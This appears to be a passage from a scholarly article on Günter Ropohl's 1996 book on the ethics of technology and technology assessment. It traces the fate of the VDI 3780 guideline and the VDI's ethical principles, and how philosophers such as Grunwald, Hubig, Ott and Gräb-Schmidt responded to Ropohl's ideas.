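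The VDI later adopted its own ranking in *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), its ethical principles for engineers, which repeats the eight values and refers to VDI 3780. In conflicts, engineers are to put human rights before considerations of utility, the public good before private interests, and sufficient safety before functioning and economy. They are also to put what is right for human beings before any rights of nature itself. The ranking answers part of the objection to the guideline. It does not settle how much safety is sufficient, and the VDI wants engineers to work out the criteria in dialogue with the public.

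### What became of the guideline and the VDI's promises

VDI 3780 found readers outside the association. Lenk and Maring report that the federal research ministry and the minister occasionally cited it as relevant to technology assessment. In 1999 the philosopher Friedrich Rapp edited *Normative Technikbewertung*, a volume on values in technology and on experience with the guideline. In late 2026, DIN Media, which sells German technical standards, still listed the 2000 edition as current. A copy costs at least 120.60 euros, although the VDI addressed the guideline to politicians and affected citizens as well as engineers.

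In the preamble to its ethical principles of 2002, the VDI promised measures to inform, advise and protect people in all questions of responsibility for technology, and to mediate between them. Under the principles, engineers who cannot resolve a moral conflict with their employer are to seek support from an institution and, if necessary, consider going public or refusing to continue the work. They are also to support the creation of suitable bodies, especially within the VDI. Such bodies were all the more necessary because the VDI acknowledges in the same document that labour law takes precedence over professional rules.

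In 2009 Ropohl complained that the VDI had done nothing up to 2008 to keep this promise. Its slogan at the time was *Sachen machen* ("making things"), which he took to mean innovation whatever the consequences. According to Lenk and Maring, VDI 3780 had already proposed commissions on engineering ethics in 1991, so the delay was longer than Ropohl mentions.

The VDI issued a revised version of its *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* in September 2021. It now ranks environmental protection alongside human rights, above considerations of utility, and adds values such as explainability and fairness for autonomous systems based on artificial intelligence. The VDI also commits to helping establish dialogue between science, business, politics and society.

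The new wording, however, is weaker on support for engineers. The VDI now "promotes" measures it had earlier promised to take. It no longer calls for new bodies within the association, and instead remarks that an office for initial advice "could" prevent conflicts from escalating. This suggests that the VDI still had no such office thirty years after the guideline first appeared.

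## How reviewers and other philosophers received the book

The VDI was slow to set up the support for engineers that Ropohl wanted. Philosophers and technology assessors paid more attention to his ideas, but they usually discussed his work as a whole rather than the 1996 book. *Physikalische Blätter*, a German physics magazine, reviewed the book in 1997, but no review from the book's first years seems to be openly available, so one has to trace its reception through later responses. Mutschler's essay on the ethical steering of technology, *Zum Problem einer ethischen Techniksteuerung* (1997), reviews Ropohl's systems theory, not the book.

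### A standard work, mentioned in passing

In December 2004, Armin Grunwald, who works at the technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, called *Ethik und Technikbewertung* a standard work. He was reviewing the Festschrift for Ropohl's 65th birthday, a collection of essays edited by Ropohl's former students Nicole Karafyllis and Tilmann Haar. He made the remark in parentheses, without giving reasons or examining the book's argument. It is good evidence that specialists knew the book, but not that they agreed with it.

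According to Grunwald, technology assessors knew Ropohl mainly for his sharp criticism of early assessment and for his work in the VDI's group on people and technology, above all on VDI 3780. Grunwald puts *vermeintlich* ("supposedly") before the faults that Ropohl found, so he probably did not accept all of the criticism, which Petermann had already disputed in 1992. He does not mention Ropohl's case against a purely individual engineering ethics, so assessors apparently knew the technology assessment half of Ropohl's synthesis much better than the ethics half.

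In October 2000, a reviewer of Rapp's volume on the guideline complained that the VDI's circle also discussed technology assessment in isolation, ignoring a large outside debate about values and public participation. Only Ropohl's contribution hinted at other perspectives.

Grunwald had mixed feelings about the Festschrift. He liked the variety of the essays and their critical reflection on Ropohl's themes. But although the title, *Technikphilosophie im Aufbruch*, suggests a philosophy of technology setting out in a new direction, he found mostly familiar questions and few new ones. He also found that the editors' two-page introduction did not describe the state of the discipline, despite its heading. He was judging the work of Ropohl's colleagues and students, so his verdict has no bearing on the quality of the 1996 book.

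Ropohl's criticism of early assessment has held up fairly well. Grunwald (2000), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung impliziert notwendigerweise Laienbeteiligung. Wirklich?*, observed that assessors were increasingly trying to shape technology and turning away from determinism, two changes Ropohl had been calling for since 1985. But Grunwald (2026), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie*, wrote that technology assessment had always rejected determinism. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless assessors rejected determinism in principle but slipped into it in practice. That would fit both Ropohl's complaint and Petermann's defence of the original concept.

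### Do institutions give individuals an excuse?

Hubig and Ropohl worked closely together on the radio course and agreed that individuals cannot carry the responsibility for technology alone. Hubig's *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik* bases technology assessment on an ethics of institutions. It never mentions Ropohl and probably dates from the early 1990s, so it is a parallel proposal rather than a reply to the book.

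Hubig begins with the kinds of uncertainty that people face. They can calculate some risks from existing data, such as failure statistics. Other risks are harder because experts disagree about what counts as proof, or because nobody knows which factors will matter when an experiment moves from the laboratory to an open field. Some interventions change what will be possible in future, for example by altering the evolution of species. An individual cannot know enough to take responsibility for all this. Institutions have more influence because they reward some aims and punish others, while organisations provide or withhold the means.

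The tropical timber boycott is one of his best examples. Hubig cites the German environment agency's view that individual consumers who stop buying tropical timber may cause more felling. Demand falls, the world price drops, and sellers have to sell more wood. Only an organised boycott, with sanctions against those who still buy, could achieve what the consumers want. Their motives are good and they have some power, but they need an institution to make that power effective.

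Hubig acknowledges that this way of thinking could let people push their own responsibility onto anonymous institutions. He answers that institutions are only "as-if subjects". Behind them are written norms and people with power, whom we can criticise and hold responsible. Those who work under these people can also bring about change. Hubig also considers the objection that an institution has no will of its own and cannot literally answer for anything. He replies that people already attack, defend and condemn institutions in moral terms, and that companies use moral arguments in their advertising.

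This works well for the Kongresshalle. If the company was responsible for failing to repair the roof, the next question is what each board member knew and did. It works less well for institutions in Hubig's broad sense, which includes the unwritten codes of a scientific discipline, such as the methods its members recognise and the benefits they expect. When a whole field goes wrong by following such a code, there may be no one in power to blame.

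Ropohl could accept Hubig's answer without changing his position much. He would have to give up the claim that nobody can be personally responsible for what happens at the level of a system, but he could still say that no single engineer is responsible for everything. His principle of subsidiarity already leaves individuals with the duties they can fulfil, and Hubig likewise wants to reform institutions so that individuals can exercise responsibility at all. In the Festschrift, Lenk and Maring similarly argue that individual and corporate ethics have to complement each other.

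Hubig also wants courts for technology, which would be stronger than Ropohl's ombudsman and comparable to the courts that deal with cartels. Individuals could appeal to them in ethical conflicts. But he does not expect law to be enough. Germany already had more than 2,000 laws, regulations and instructions on environmental protection alone, and much of the shaping of technology took place where no law applied.

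On conflicts between values, Hubig offers more guidance than the VDI's list of eight. He finds conflicts between all of them and also within each. Hydropower, for example, saves resources but can destroy landscapes and habitats, although all of these belong under environmental quality. Hubig therefore introduces two more basic kinds of value:

| Basic value | What it protects | Hubig's example of a threat to it |
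|---|---|---|
| Option values | people's ability to choose differently later | committing too early to one way of supplying energy |
| Legacy values | the social and cultural conditions in which people form an identity | destroying a landscape so that people no longer feel at home in it |

Hubig puts legacies before options when the two conflict. He argues that people need a secure identity to choose at all, however many options they have, and that with one they can create new options. This is plausible for extreme cases, such as the collapse of a community, but in ordinary disputes people will disagree about which traditions are necessary for their identity and which are merely familiar. Ropohl's rule that preventing evils comes before increasing goods is easier to apply, because most people can recognise a serious injury without a theory of identity.

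### Must laypeople take part?

Even a factual comparison can depend on a value judgement. Hubig recalls that the German environment agency declared plastic bags less harmful than recycled paper bags in 1988, then declared the opposite in 1990. The agency had given more weight to air pollution in one comparison and to waste water in the other.

Barbara Skorupinski and Konrad Ott made this kind of dependence the starting point of *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Ethik* (2000), a book from a three-year research project at ETH Zurich. They use *Technikfolgenabschätzung* in the title to mean technology assessment as a whole. Grunwald sums up their argument in three theses: technology assessment always involves ethical questions, it therefore requires the people concerned to take part in a reasoned discussion, and laypeople must take part in judging a technology's consequences.

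Skorupinski and Ott draw on discourse ethics, a theory that tests norms by whether everyone affected could agree to them in a free and fair discussion. Their premise is that a risk is, in principle, acceptable only if the people it may harm give free and informed consent. They want neutral moderators, an open outcome and equal access to information, but they do not insist on consensus. Participants do not vote, and those who disagree may add a minority opinion.

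To connect ethics with technology assessment, Ropohl begins with an engineer who is asked to do too much, and looks for companies, associations and public bodies that can help. Skorupinski and Ott begin with the value judgements inside an assessment and ask who has the right to make them. They therefore have more to say than Ropohl about how to run a fair discussion, but less about employment, training and power within companies. Ropohl needs rules for such a discussion to deal with the lone objector to a motorway. Under the Zurich rules, that person could put the objection on record. This prevents a veto, but a recorded objection is not consent, so the procedure does not meet the demanding premise behind it.

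Grunwald agrees that assessment always involves values but denies that laypeople must always take part. He argues that most technical decisions are routine. An engineer choosing between iron and aluminium for a component relies on accepted norms and needs no public debate about them. Grunwald also counts a manager's choice between two production plants as routine, and usually even an authority's decision on whether to permit a chemical factory. He sets four conditions for such cases: the accepted norms must cover the values at stake, the people concerned must interpret the norms in much the same way, they must accept them, and people must actually follow them.

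The chemical factory is a doubtful example, since its neighbours may well dispute what the norms allow. But Grunwald's general point is sound, because if every decision needed a discussion among everyone affected, there would be little time for anything else. He expects Skorupinski and Ott to answer that only the people affected may decide whether a case is routine, and he considers this consistent but unrealistic. People would have to take part in deciding whether their participation was needed.

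Ropohl is closer to Grunwald here, since he asks for a joint answer only in complicated cases. He can also help with what Grunwald calls the great challenge, recognising when a case is no longer routine. Experts failed to recognise this with nuclear power, when they tried in vain to win people over with "objective" risk studies. In Ropohl's scheme, engineers who work on a technology early can warn others that the familiar norms may not cover it.

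### From a rule to electricity policy

In an essay for the Festschrift, Ott also applied Ropohl's ethics to the future of German electricity generation, starting from Ropohl's rule on evils and goods. According to Grunwald's review, Ott saw the country facing a choice between two possible paths and made recommendations for electricity policy and emissions trading.

The rule suits this problem if damage from climate change counts as an evil and additional or cheaper electricity as a good. Policy-makers could then not justify the damage simply by pointing to economic gains. But here too there are evils on both sides, such as unreliable power supplies or sudden unemployment in a mining region, so policy-makers still have to decide how quickly to change course. Engineers and economists have to supply the facts for that decision.

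In a postscript, Ott predicted that Germany would not take the path his ethics recommended, because the coal and energy lobby had intervened. Grunwald remarked that this might encourage people who are sceptical about ethics. The lobby's intervention supports Ropohl's view that moral arguments need institutions behind them, but it is also a problem for him, because he wants industry to help steer technology, and the companies with the most to lose would then take part in the decisions. Ropohl's best defence is that these companies already influence policy, and that a public procedure would at least force them to give reasons that others can examine.

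### What a procedure assumes about people

The Protestant theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt devoted about a hundred pages of her habilitation thesis, *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente* (2002), to Ropohl's ethics of technology. She discusses him alongside the philosopher Walther Christoph Zimmerli and argues that every ethics rests on a particular understanding of human beings and their reality. She defends this against those who rely on discussion and procedures, and against utilitarians who in her view oversimplify such basic questions. A separate part of the thesis covers the understanding of the human being, and she ends with a Christian conception of freedom. She also thinks, and Ropohl would hardly deny, that the ethics of technology concerns human action in general and not just the work of technologists.

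Her general objection applies to Ropohl wherever he asks the people affected to work out an answer together. If they discuss whether mobile phones help or hinder personal development, one of the VDI's eight values, they can compare their experiences, but to reach a judgement they need some idea of what a good human life is like. A fair discussion may bring their ideas into the open, but it cannot establish which one is right.

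Ropohl has a good reply for most technologies. A Protestant and an atheist can agree that a conference hall should not collapse on people, even if they disagree about what a human being is. In a society with many beliefs, it would also be unfair to base everyone's decisions on one group's understanding of humanity. Ropohl's warning to engineers against imposing their private values on other people applies to theologians too.

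The reply does not show that technology assessment can do without assumptions about people. Grunwald now calls the human being a "blind spot" of the field. Assessors deal with people in social roles, as experts, consumers or citizens, and take the rest for granted. He finds that they implicitly rely on a fairly clear picture of people as free and equal, able to reason together and able to learn from their mistakes. Ropohl's proposal also depends on people being like this.

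Gräb-Schmidt's objection is strongest for technologies that may change people themselves. Grunwald's examples include genetic changes that future generations would inherit. He leaves open whether removing a disease-causing gene would affect a person's identity, but he expects far-reaching consequences if parents could order genetic improvements. People may disagree about whether such improvements are an evil because they disagree about what a human being is. Ropohl's rule cannot settle that dispute, and the children concerned have no way to join the discussion.

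### The book today

The book still appears on reading lists. *Ethics of technology*, a list from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), includes it alongside the 2021 edition of *Handbuch Technikethik*. Lehrerfortbildung BW recommends it to ethics teachers in Baden-Württemberg. The book has also reached readers outside philosophy. *Literatur zu einigen Themenbereichen, die in der Vorlesung angesprochen wurden*, a 2006 lecture reading list from Universität Duisburg-Essen, includes it under the heading of intelligence and computers.

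Such entries show that teachers consider the book worth reading, but not that philosophers still argue about it. Gräb-Schmidt's detailed discussion of Ropohl's ethics and Ott's use of it are both more than twenty years old. Little or no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to engage with the 1996 book. When Grunwald wrote about the profession's ethos in the 2013 edition of the handbook, he referred readers to *Technik und Ethik*, the collection Ropohl edited with Lenk.

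Ropohl's demand that technologies be assessed during development remains more current than the book. Grunwald now names constructive technology assessment and value sensitive design as prominent examples of the view that people shape technology. In constructive technology assessment, assessors work with developers and other groups while a technology is still taking shape, and in value sensitive design, designers consider human values from the start. Both resemble Ropohl's innovative technology assessment, but this does not prove that he influenced them, since according to Petermann the founders of technology assessment had wanted much the same.
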